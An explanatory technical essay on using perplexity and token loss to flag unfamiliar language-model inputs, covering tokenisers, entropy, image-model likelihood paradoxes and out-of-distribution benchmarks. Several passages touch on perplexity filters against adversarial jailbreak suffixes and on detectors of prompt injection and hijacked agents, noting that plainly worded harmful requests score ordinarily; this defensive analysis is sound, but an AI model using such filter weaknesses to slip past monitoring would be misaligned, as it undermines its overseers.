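# Perplexity and Token Loss as Signals That a Language Model's Input Is Unfamiliar

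## How a language model scores the text it reads

Perplexity is the standard measure of how well a language model predicts a piece of text. A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Training adjusts the program to give a high probability to whatever actually came next in its training data. Researchers mostly use perplexity to compare models, running two of them on the same text and preferring the one with the lower perplexity. They can also use it to compare texts under a single model, since perplexity is low for text the model predicts well and high for text it predicts badly. Researchers have used it this way to flag inputs unlike the model's training data and to filter out prompts that contain an adversarial suffix, a string found by automated search that makes a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

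### From probabilities to perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A program called the tokeniser splits the text, usually keeping a common word as one token and breaking a rare word into several. At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where "blue", "green" and "clear" are likely continuations and "refrigerator" is not.

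When the model reads a prompt, the next token is already on the page, so one can look up the probability the model gave it. The token loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

ℓₜ = −ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the bar means "given the tokens before it". A token with probability 1 has a loss of zero, and each halving of the probability adds about 0.69 nats. With base-2 logarithms the unit would be the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Token loss is also called surprisal, where "surprise" means only low probability.

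The logarithm is there for convenience. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. The trouble with the sum is that it grows with length, so any long text looks improbable. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, tried the probability of the whole sentence as a score, found it highly sensitive to length, and used an average per token instead. Take a text of four tokens:

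| Token | Probability | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 2nd | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 3rd | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| 4th | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Mean | | 2.25 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss:

perplexity = exp[(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / n]

The perplexity of these four tokens is about 9.5. On average, the model predicted them as well as if it had chosen evenly among nine or ten options at each step. *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* calls this interpretation the "branching factor", and *The Languini Kitchen* (2023) describes perplexity as the effective vocabulary size of a uniform model. In a short text, a single token can change the perplexity a lot. The fourth token here accounts for just over half of the total loss, and without it the perplexity would be 4.3.

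Loss needs the actual token. Before that token arrives, the model's own probabilities already fix what loss to expect, and this expectation is the next-token entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p(v) is the probability the model gives v at that position. Two positions can have the same loss but different entropy. Suppose the observed token had a probability of 0.01 at both, so that each has a loss of 4.61 nats and contributes equally to perplexity. At the first position, the model had spread its probability evenly over a hundred surnames. The entropy is also 4.61 nats, so the loss is no higher than the model's predictions implied. At the second, the model had given a different token a probability of 0.99. The entropy is about 0.06 nats, and the loss is about eighty times the entropy.

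A token's loss also depends on how much text comes before it. Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports results for GPT-2 large, an older OpenAI model that takes at most 1,024 tokens at once. The model's perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard test set of Wikipedia text, is 19.44 when the text is split into separate blocks. On the same text, it falls to 16.44 when the blocks overlap so that nearly every token has at least 512 others before it. A short prompt may therefore score high partly because it is short. *Ask a Local* (2025), which presents a method for finding made-up passages in model answers, excludes up to five opening tokens of each question from its baseline because the first few often have higher perplexity.

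### Scores from different tokenisers

Perplexity is calculated per token, so it depends on how the tokeniser splits the text. Suppose a second model gives the text in the table the same overall probability, 1 in 8,000, but its tokeniser splits the text into six tokens instead of four. The total loss is still 8.99 nats, but the mean loss per token is 1.50 nats and the perplexity is 4.5. That is less than half the first model's perplexity, although the two models predicted the text equally well.

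Token loss also depends on vocabulary size. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) considers models that have different vocabulary sizes and assign equal probability to every token. A model with V tokens then has a mean loss of ln V, so ranking the models by token loss puts the one with the smallest vocabulary first, even though none has learned anything. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well language models fit text, describes giving every model the same vocabulary as the most rigorous solution.

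That is no help with models that already exist. The usual remedy for those is to divide by bytes, the units in which a computer stores text, because the number of bytes belongs to the text and not to the tokeniser. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (mean token loss in nats ÷ ln 2)

If the text in the example is 20 bytes long, both models come out at 0.65 bits per byte, as they should.

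Loss per byte is fairer, but Schaeffer and Koyejo show that it still isn't neutral. Untrained models get their best bits-per-byte score on English web text with a vocabulary of around 24,000 tokens. The best size is 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. This happens because common tokenisers build their vocabulary from data, so frequent strings become single tokens. Even a model that guesses evenly among tokens then gives frequent strings a higher probability, so part of its score comes from the tokeniser.

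An alarm that uses a single reference model (the model whose probabilities supply the score, which need not be the model under protection) mostly avoids the problems of comparing models, but its perplexity threshold can't be reused with a different model. Even with one model, scores can mislead because a tokeniser cuts some texts into much smaller pieces than others. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), on comparing models across languages, describes a model trained on one language that is then given text in another language with a different script. The tokeniser has no pieces for the new script, so it falls back on very small units, down to single bytes. The token count rises and the perplexity falls, even though the model doesn't know the language. This is a theoretical example and not a measurement, but it suggests that the most foreign text in a batch could look ordinary to an alarm. Dividing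 by bytes instead of tokens removes the effect of the inflated token count but introduces another bias, because the usual encoding uses one byte for an English letter and three for a letter of the Hindi script.

### Loss on the input and loss on the output

A language model produces token probabilities for both the prompt it reads and the answer it writes, so loss can be computed for each. Input loss measures how well the model predicted text written by someone else, whereas output loss measures how probable the model's own tokens were. Output loss tends to be low because those tokens are usually drawn from the same probabilities used to compute it. High output loss suggests that no possible answer was much more probable than the others.

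Input loss and output loss can easily differ. "wat iz 2 pluss 2" should have a high input loss, but the answer "4" should have a low output loss. A question about the name of the user's grandmother's dog is ordinary English with a low input loss, yet the model has no basis for predicting one name over another. *Ask a Local* relies on this difference. It compares several models' perplexities on an answer and uses the question, which is not expected to contain invented content, to put the models on a common scale.

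The older detectors that Arora and colleagues compare differ in a similar way. One uses the perplexity of the input under a language model. The other uses a classifier's confidence in its own label, which is the largest probability it gives to any label. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed this confidence score as a baseline. Only input loss scores the prompt as text, and a filter can compute it before the model generates any output, although authors sometimes group both measures under "uncertainty".

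### What counts as out of distribution

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the data a model trained on. The definition concerns the kind of text, not the exact string, since most longer prompts are strings that nobody has typed before. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, there was little doubt about which inputs qualified, because the training set was a known collection and the experimenters had kept those inputs out of it. They trained one classifier on IMDB film reviews and then gave it reviews of consumer products. They trained another on 15 of 20 newsgroup subjects and used the other five as out-of-distribution inputs.

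It is hard to be certain that a text is unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the web. The training data probably includes film reviews, product reviews and all 20 newsgroups. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) says the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text has become blurry. The review *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) includes the deliberately provocative argument that, for models with extremely large English training sets, the vast majority of uses are close to the training distribution.

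Researchers who want a clear case of unfamiliar input have had to build one. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. They then put typos into the test stories. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how a tokeniser split the word. "Out of distribution" has a definite meaning in this setup, but the model is a toy with only 25 million parameters.

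*OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle images as well as text, estimated how much real models' training data overlapped with a set of supposedly unfamiliar material. It estimated with 95% confidence that at least 90% of open-source models had an overlap of no more than 5%. This is decent support for calling the material unfamiliar to open-source models as a group, but not to any particular model. Checking the overlap directly also requires access to the training data, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

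For a web-trained model, it seems more sensible to treat familiarity as a matter of degree. A text is more familiar when the training data contained more text like it.

Training lowers a model's token loss on the training data. Kinds of text that were common in that data should therefore get a low loss, and kinds that were rare or absent should get a high one, which is why a high loss can suggest that a text is unfamiliar. This is an inference from how training works, not a guarantee. Text unlike anything in the training data can still get a low loss if it is predictable, meaning that its tokens are easy to guess from the ones before them.

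### From a score to a detector

A perplexity detector flags every input whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold. (Arora and colleagues use the reciprocal of perplexity, so their detector flags low scores instead.) The detection rate is the share of inputs the detector should flag that it does flag. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags by mistake. Lowering the perplexity threshold can raise either rate but never lower it.

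To compare detectors without choosing a single threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve, called the AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe it as the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

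AUROC can make a detector look much better than it is, because it averages over every threshold, including many that no operator would tolerate. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested FastDetectGPT, which uses a reference model's token probabilities to spot machine-written text. On text that came straight from a model, it had an AUROC of 0.990 and caught 91.2% of cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. On human text that a model had rewritten, its AUROC fell only to 0.874, but it caught just 30.8% of cases at the same false-positive rate.

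When attacks are rare, a detector's false alarms can far outnumber its correct ones. Suppose 10 prompts in 10,000 are attacks, and a detector catches 80% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It raises 8 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a real example, using a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. When attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was set to catch about 80% of them, the detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. It was built to detect hijacked agents, not unusual text, but the same arithmetic applies to any score.

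*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) evaluates detectors of malicious instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads. It set the threshold to wrongly flag 1% of harmless examples, using the same harmless examples it then tested on. The paper acknowledges that this favours the detectors, because a deployed system has to fix its threshold in advance. That is difficult with perplexity because source code, shopping lists and Hindi may score differently from English prose. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of last month's harmless prompts may therefore flag quite a different share once the mix of users changes.

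## Why low perplexity does not show that text is familiar

A text can have low perplexity because the model's probabilities fit it well or because the text is inherently predictable. Only the fit depends on training, but perplexity combines both effects in a single number.

### The two parts of the loss

Suppose a prompt comes from some source, such as a web forum or a company's order forms. Let q(x) be the probability that the source produces the text x, and p(x) the probability that the reference model gives to the same text. The expected loss on a text from this source is

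expected loss = −Σ q(x) ln p(x)

where the sum runs over all possible texts. For any single text, it is also true that

−ln p(x) = −ln q(x) + ln [q(x) / p(x)]

because the two q(x) terms cancel. Averaging over the source then gives

expected loss = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

H(q) is −Σ q(x) ln q(x), the entropy of the source. This loss would remain even if the model's probabilities matched the source exactly. If a source chooses between two words by tossing a fair coin, training cannot bring the expected loss on that word below 0.69 nats. KL(q‖p) is Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)], the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the extra loss from the mismatch between the model and the source. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. Dividing both terms by the average number of tokens in a text puts them in nats per token.

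*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) uses this identity to explain odd results with image models, and states that it also covers discrete data, which includes text. The paper points out that the entropy of the source does not depend on the model. Perplexity is usually used to compare models on the same text, where the entropy is the same for both models and any difference in expected loss comes from the mismatch. An alarm for unfamiliar input compares different texts under one model, so the entropy no longer cancels.

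Take two sources. One is a busy forum of a kind that was common in the training data. The other is a machine that prints status reports in a rigid format the model has never met. The figures are invented, in nats per token:

| | Forum posts | Status reports |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the source | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Mismatch | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Expected loss | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Perplexity | 22 | 7.4 |

The mismatch is twelve times as large for the status reports as for the forum posts, but the reports' perplexity is a third of the posts'. An alarm with a perplexity threshold of 15 would flag the typical forum post and pass the typical status report. A better model would not help much, because the forum posts would have a perplexity of 20 even with no mismatch. The mismatch on the status reports would have to reach 2.3 nats per token before their perplexity was as high as the forum posts' is now.

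These are averages, and the losses of individual texts might overlap enough to weaken the result. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem bound the effect of this overlap with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its mean. If μ is the gap between the two expected losses and σ² is the sum of the two variances, a random text from the low-loss source has a lower loss than a random text from the other with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². The gap here is 1.1 nats, so if the mean loss of individual texts has a standard deviation of 0.3 nats in both groups, the bound is 85%. The alarm's AUROC would then be at most 0.15, much worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Longer texts would usually lower the AUROC further, because averaging over more tokens reduces the variance.

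A single prompt's score can't be separated into entropy and mismatch, because both are defined for a source of text and one prompt could come from many sources. A nurse's question about a drug dose could count as a sample of English prose, of medical questions or of that nurse's own messages, and each of these sources has its own entropy and mismatch.

Subtracting next-token entropy from the loss does not reliably measure the mismatch between the model and the source. Next-token entropy is the expected loss under the model's own predictions, which can differ from the source's entropy. Suppose that throughout the status reports the model spreads its probability evenly over about 7.4 options, and that the right token is always among them. Its next-token entropy and its loss are then both 2.0 nats, so the subtraction gives zero. The mismatch is nevertheless 1.2 nats, because the model's predictions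 are more spread out than the source's distribution.

### A good fit without exposure

Even if an alarm could measure the mismatch on its own, a small mismatch would not show that the model had been trained on that kind of text, because models generalise. A model trained on many recipes and many legal contracts may predict a recipe written as a contract quite well, even if its training data contained no such recipes.

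Image models allow a cleaner check than language models trained on web text, because the experimenter knows exactly which images the model trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow gives each image a likelihood, much as a language model gives text a probability. They report it as bits per dimension, a loss averaged over the numbers that make up the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. The average was 3.386 on the training images and 3.464 on unseen test images from the same collection, so exposure lowered the loss by only 0.078 bits per dimension.

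Those test images were of a familiar kind. CIFAR-100 is a harder case because its photographs have the same style but show other categories of object. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, tried to separate the two collections by likelihood alone. The AUROC was 0.582 with Glow and 0.526 with PixelCNN++, another image model, which is little better than the 0.5 expected from chance. The two collections look so alike that their entropies are presumably close, so the mismatch on the new categories was most likely small too.

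A model may predict an obscure notation badly even if the notation appeared a handful of times in its training data, so high perplexity doesn't prove that the model was never trained on text of that kind.

### Predictable text that scores low

Repetition is the simplest way to give unfamiliar text a low perplexity. A string of 20 random tokens with a loss of 8 nats each has a perplexity of nearly 3,000. If a prompt contains ten copies of the string in a row, the model can copy the later ones from the first, and their tokens might have a loss of only 0.1 nats each. The mean loss over all 200 tokens would then be 0.89 nats, which gives a perplexity of 2.4. The string is just as strange as before, and the prompt as a whole is probably stranger, but the prompt's perplexity is lower than that of nearly any ordinary prose.

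Text can also have low perplexity because the prompt supplies its own pattern. A table with an unfamiliar layout may have a high loss in its first two rows and a low loss in the next fifty. A long email thread quotes its earlier messages in full, and the model can predict the repeated text by copying it. In both cases, the model can use what came earlier in the prompt without having been trained on that particular content.

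Low perplexity is harder to interpret in boilerplate. A standard software licence has low perplexity because the model was probably trained on thousands of copies of it. A company's internal form that was not in the training data may score just as low, because forms are repetitive and the wording between the fields is formulaic.

Prose written by other language models is probably the most important case in practice, since so much text now comes from them. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, measured the perplexity of answers by people and by models to the same questions. One collection, HC3, pairs human answers with ChatGPT's. For the other, ELI5, they had the model Mistral-7B answer questions from a Reddit forum. They matched the answers for length, to within 20% of the word count, and scored them with five older models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families. These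 are the median perplexities for two of the five:

| Reference model | Collection | Human answers | Model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | HC3 | 44.31 | 11.35 |
| GPT-2 Small | ELI5 | 40.43 | 17.99 |
| GPT-2 XL | HC3 | 26.42 | 6.38 |
| GPT-2 XL | ELI5 | 25.08 | 10.02 |

Across all five reference models, the median perplexity of model-written answers was between 0.24 and 0.45 times that of human-written answers. GPT-2 XL, which has about thirteen times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, gave lower perplexities to both kinds of answer, but the ratio hardly changed. A detector that flagged high perplexity as machine-written would therefore do far worse than chance. With GPT-2 Small on HC3, its AUROC would be 0.09, while flagging low perplexity would give 0.91.

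OpenAI released GPT-2 three years before ChatGPT, so GPT-2's training data included a great deal of human writing from the web but can't have included any of ChatGPT's answers. If we read "different source" strictly, ChatGPT's answers came from the new source, yet they scored as far more familiar than the human writing. I would not put much weight on this, because ChatGPT's answers resemble the tidy explanatory prose that was already common online, and GPT-2 may well have been trained on plenty of it.

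Baidya and colleagues attribute the gap to training that pushes models towards fluent, high-probability wording. The sampling method probably adds to it. They generated the Mistral answers with settings that favour likelier tokens and exclude the least likely ones, which directly lowers the entropy of the source. They tested only Mistral-7B and ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5, so the size of the gap for current models is an open question.

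### Familiar text that scores high

Errors in the other direction are just as easy to produce. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, give GPT-2's perplexity for three short sentences:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
| This film is goodd | 1044.97 |

"This film is bad" is a very familiar sentence, but its perplexity under GPT-2 is 74% higher than that of "This film is good". If each word is one token, the whole difference comes from the last word, and GPT-2 gave "good" between five and nine times the probability of "bad", depending on whether the calculation counts the first word. The difference reflects which opinion is more likely to follow "This film is" and doesn't show whether the model's training data included film reviews.

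The extra "d" multiplies the perplexity by more than seven. Typing errors are common on the web, so misspelt text in general is familiar, but any particular error is improbable because there are so many ways to misspell a word. All three scores are also high compared with the median human answer in HC3, which scored 44.31 under GPT-2 Small. Those answers run to whole paragraphs, while a four-word sentence gives the model almost no context for its predictions.

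Numbers and codes have a high loss that no training can remove. Each digit of a random six-digit code has an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, so the code has an expected loss of at least 13.8 nats under any model. A model trained on a million messages containing such codes can learn their format but cannot predict the digits better than chance. Perplexity also depends on the tokeniser. A perfectly fitted model has a perplexity of 10 on the code if each digit is a token, but 1,000 if the tokeniser groups digits in threes.

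Names, addresses, part numbers and passwords are also hard to predict. A delivery note full of them could have higher perplexity than a page of philosophy, even though delivery notes may be routine input for the system. A harmful request in ordinary prose contains few such surprises, so its wording does not raise its perplexity.

### The same failure in image models

Researchers first ran into this problem with images, and it surprised those who had hoped to use likelihood to detect unfamiliar inputs. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The average loss on SVHN was 2.389 bits per dimension, more than 1 bit per dimension lower than on the CIFAR-10 test images. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image.

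The same thing happened when a model was trained on FashionMNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothes, and tested on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. The loss was 2.958 on clothing images held out from training and 1.833 on digits. It also happened with two other types of model, including PixelCNN, which predicts each piece of an image from the pieces before it, much as a language model does with text. Averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because the house numbers had a lower loss throughout training.

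The effect ran in one direction only: a model trained on the house numbers in SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to the photographs in CIFAR-10. Images of a single flat colour received the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Nalisnick and colleagues explained this by the spread of the pixel values. The two collections have roughly the same average pixel values, but SVHN varies less around them, so its images sit in the middle of the region where the model assigns high likelihood. They could raise the likelihood of either collection just by making its images greyer.

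Serrà and colleagues looked at twelve image collections and proposed a more general cause, the complexity of the image. They measured complexity by the size of the file after compression with a standard method such as PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was stronger than −0.9. They remark that compressed size alone could detect unfamiliar images about as well as the trained model's likelihood. In a separate test, they averaged neighbouring pixels in images of random noise over larger and larger blocks until only a flat colour was left. The likelihood rose at every step, although none of these images resembled the training data.

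They then subtracted the compressed size from the model's loss. The table gives the AUROC of Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, before and after:

| Test images | Loss alone | Loss minus compressed size |
|---|---|---|
| Flat colours | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.001 | 1.000 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Other objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 |
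| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The correction is a kind of likelihood ratio in which the compression program serves as the second, more general model. The left-hand column, which shows loss alone, is more relevant here. Loss identified random noise as unfamiliar every time, but it almost always rated handwritten digits as more familiar than the animals and vehicles the model was trained on, even though noise and digits are equally foreign to that model. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that complexity also strongly affects diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images.

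Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's identity accounts for all this. House numbers have a lower entropy than photographs of animals and vehicles, and the difference can outweigh a large mismatch. But they did not measure either term, because entropy is hard to estimate for data with thousands of dimensions. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) offers some experimental support. Adding noise to out-of-distribution images raises their entropy, and in one demonstration the AUROC quickly approached 1 once the noise passed a small threshold. This fits the explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of entropy, since noise could also increase the mismatch.

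A rival explanation is that the models were not good enough. A perfect model of anim ​als and vehicles would give practically no likelihood to a house number, so the mismatch would be enormous, whatever the entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the explanation. This objection seems weaker for a language model trained on much of the web. Its training data contain a little of almost everything, so even a perfect model of that data would give some probability to status reports and repeated strings, and their low entropy could then keep their perplexity low.

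One response is to also treat unusually low loss as suspicious. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tests whether a batch of inputs has about the same average likelihood as the training data. Applied to text, such a test would catch the string pasted ten times. It fails when text from an unfamiliar source has the usual average likelihood. In the paper's experiments, a Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR images likelihoods so close to those of faces that the test could not reliably reject the CIFAR images without also rejecting faces. In the invented example above, status reports with a mismatch of 2.3 nats would have exactly the same expected loss as the forum posts.

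### Changes of coordinates

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) makes a more radical objection. For continuous data, a likelihood is a density, meaning probability per unit of length or volume, so it depends on how the data are recorded. If a number x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, its density is 1 everywhere, and 0.1 and 0.9 look equally normal. Recording x² instead loses no information, since the square root recovers x, but the squares of small numbers crowd together near zero. The density at x² is 1/(2x), which is 5 when x is 0.1 and 0.56 when x is 0.9. The first value now has nine times the density of the second and so looks more normal.

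Le Lan and Dinh argue that whether something is an anomaly shouldn't depend on how we represent it. They show that a suitable change of coordinates can make the density flat, or put any chosen points in any order of density. This holds even for a model that has learned the true density perfectly.

Le Lan and Dinh limit their argument to continuous inputs, and it does not carry over to text as it stands. Re-encoding continuous data can change its density by stretching or compressing volume, but a text has a probability, which a reversible re-encoding leaves unchanged. If a text has a probability of 1 in 8,000, replacing every letter with a different number does not change that. The nearest equivalent for text is changing the tokeniser, which leaves the total probability alone but changes the number of tokens in the average. This can reorder texts by perplexity, but it can't produce every possible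 ranking.

Coordinates also cannot fully explain the image results. The PixelCNN that Nalisnick and colleagues used gave probabilities to discrete pixel values, as a language model does to tokens, and it still gave higher probabilities to images of house numbers than to the kind of images it was trained on. Therefore, of the two theoretical arguments, only the one from entropy matters for text.

Part of Le Lan and Dinh's argument still holds. They note that there are infinitely many ways to pick out a set of "normal" inputs that holds 95% of the probability, and that probability alone doesn't determine which to choose. For example, if a text can contain any of a million equally likely reference codes, each code has a probability of one in a million, but none is unusual. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as unusual before using a score to detect it.

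### Low perplexity on a wrong answer

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that perplexity can be very low even where a model is wrong. They study a copying task in which the model reads a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol, and must then write out the same string. They compute perplexity on the correct copy, using the probability the model gives to each correct bit.

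The theorem assumes that the model is a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most current language models. It also assumes that the model's method of encoding token positions satisfies a technical condition called compactness, as most common methods do, according to the paper. The model must always output the token to which it assigns the highest probability, and it must never assign a token zero probability. Finally, there must be an infinite string of bits for which the model correctly copies the first n bits, for every n, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than 1/2.

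Under those assumptions, the model copies some other string wrongly at every sufficiently large length, even though its mean loss on that string is at most slightly above −ln(1 − γ). If the model gives each correct bit a probability of at least 0.99, this bound corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.01. If the model is completely certain, its perplexity on the wrongly copied strings tends to 1, the lowest possible value.

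The proof flips a single bit in the string that the model copies well. Pasten and colleagues showed earlier that such a transformer gives almost the same predictions for two long inputs that differ in a small enough fraction of their positions and end in the same symbol. So, given the changed string, the model still writes out the original and gets the flipped bit wrong. The loss on that bit may be large, but the average spreads it over the whole string. Suppose the string has 1,000 bits, the flipped one has a loss of 10 nats and the rest have 0.01 each. The mean loss is 0.02 nats, and the perplexity is 1.02 instead of 1.01.

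Veličković and colleagues checked this with a small transformer trained on copying and with Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. They compared all-zero strings with the same strings ending in a one. As the strings grew longer, their perplexities converged, while the probability of copying the final one correctly collapsed. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early, but they showed the same trend.

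The paper also describes a transformer trained to say whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, with a copy of the model saved every 100 training steps. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, copies with lower perplexity were nearly always more accurate (correlation −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation turned positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. Each mistake by a confident model raised its perplexity sharply. The paper is about choosing between models, and this experiment may be more worrying for that purpose than the theorem.

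The theorem shows much less about screening inputs than its title might suggest. It concerns the loss on a correct answer, and a filter reading a prompt doesn't have that answer. It proves that certain strings exist, but not how often users would type them. It also doesn't establish whether those strings are unfamiliar, because the proof doesn't use the training data. The theorem is therefore consistent with low input loss being a good sign of familiar text. The arguments against that view are based on entropy and generalisation.

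Averaging loss over a whole prompt can hide a few very unlikely tokens. If a prompt has 2,000 ordinary tokens with a loss of 3 nats each, inserting 20 bizarre tokens with a loss of 10 nats each raises the perplexity of the whole prompt only from 20.1 to 21.5. Switching to a chattier user would probably change it more.

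## Out-of-distribution tests and the correction by a second model

The forum posts and status reports above were invented, so they show that perplexity can rank texts wrongly but not how often it does. To measure that, researchers fine-tune a language model (train it briefly on extra text) on one collection of texts and test it on another. Because they chose both collections, they know which texts come from outside the fine-tuning collection. The results depend mostly on how the two collections differ.

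### Background shift and semantic shift

Arora and colleagues divide the features of a text into semantic features, which depend on the label a classifier has to assign, and background features, which do not. The words that make a film review positive are semantic features, while genre and formality are background features. A background shift changes the style, genre or domain but not the categories. For example, book reviews on GoodReads and film reviews on IMDB use similar words of praise, but "book" is common on one site and "movie" on the other. A semantic shift introduces something missing from training, such as a request for meal vouchers sent to a system that books flights. Real inputs often shift in both ways, and Arora and colleagues classify each case by the more prominent shift.

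They tested 14 pairs of English collections. For each pair, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, on one collection and used its perplexity as the score. For comparison, they also fine-tuned RoBERTa Base, a model of about the same size, to predict that collection's labels, and used its confidence in the label it predicted as a second score. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

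| Familiar collection | Foreign collection | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Background shift* | | | |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | IMDB (whole film reviews) | 0.979 | 0.662 |
| SST-2 | Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.969 | 0.826 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 0.989 | 0.859 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 0.866 | 0.618 |
| SNLI | RTE | 0.946 | 0.787 |
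| SNLI | MNLI | 0.967 | 0.756 |
| RTE | SNLI | 0.812 | 0.451 |
| RTE | MNLI | 0.814 | 0.555 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 0.757 | 0.561 |
| MNLI | RTE | 0.680 | 0.765 |
| *Semantic shift* | | | |
| HuffPost news, 5 commonest topics | The other 36 topics | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Wikipedia, 4 categories | 10 other categories | 0.754 | 0.888 |

In SNLI, MNLI and RTE, the task is to say whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first. Perplexity outperformed confidence on 11 of the 12 background shifts, with an average AUROC of 0.88 against 0.67, but did worse on both semantic shifts.

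Two pairs are weak evidence about semantic shift, but a controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. Arora and colleagues started with 40 news topics in the familiar set and moved them to the foreign set ten at a time, which made confidence a better detector. They also added unrelated passages to the end of film-review sentences, using Wikipedia text for the familiar set and online comments for the foreign set. Perplexity became a better detector as the passages grew from 25 to 200 words.

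Bayes' rule explains why a classifier's confidence does not detect background shift. If the background features b are independent of the semantic features s and of the label y, the probability of the label is proportional to p(b) × p(s | y) × p(y). The factor p(b) is the same for every label, so it cancels. A classifier that followed this rule exactly would be equally confident about a film review and a book review with the same words of praise.

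A language model's probability for the whole text is p(b) × p(s), so it should respond to both kinds of shift. It probably detects semantic shift poorly because few tokens carry the change, while perplexity averages over all of them. Suppose news items are 50 tokens long and their mean losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. A new topic that adds 1 nat to five of the tokens raises the mean by only 0.1 nats, which gives an AUROC of 0.59. A new style that adds 1 nat to every token gives 0.99. The assumptions in this example are made up, but the two AUROCs are fairly close to the results for news topics and for the easier background shifts.

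Larger models helped only in some cases. With IMDB as the in-distribution dataset and Yelp as the out-of-distribution one, RoBERTa Large raised the AUROC of confidence from 0.671 to 0.745. GPT-2 Medium did slightly worse than GPT-2 Small on this pair, at 0.755. On news topics, neither score changed by more than 0.015. All four models are very small by today's standards, so the exact numbers are now of historical interest.

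The AUROCs also make both detectors look better than they are. At a threshold that catches 95% of the new news topics, perplexity wrongly flags 88.5% of the familiar ones and confidence flags 75.7%. Perplexity does better on the Wikipedia categories, wrongly flagging 78.3% compared with 86.3% for confidence. Even on a background shift, from IMDB to Yelp, perplexity flags 70.2% of the familiar reviews. The rate is close to usable only on the easiest pairs, such as SST-2 to Yelp, where it is 5.2%.

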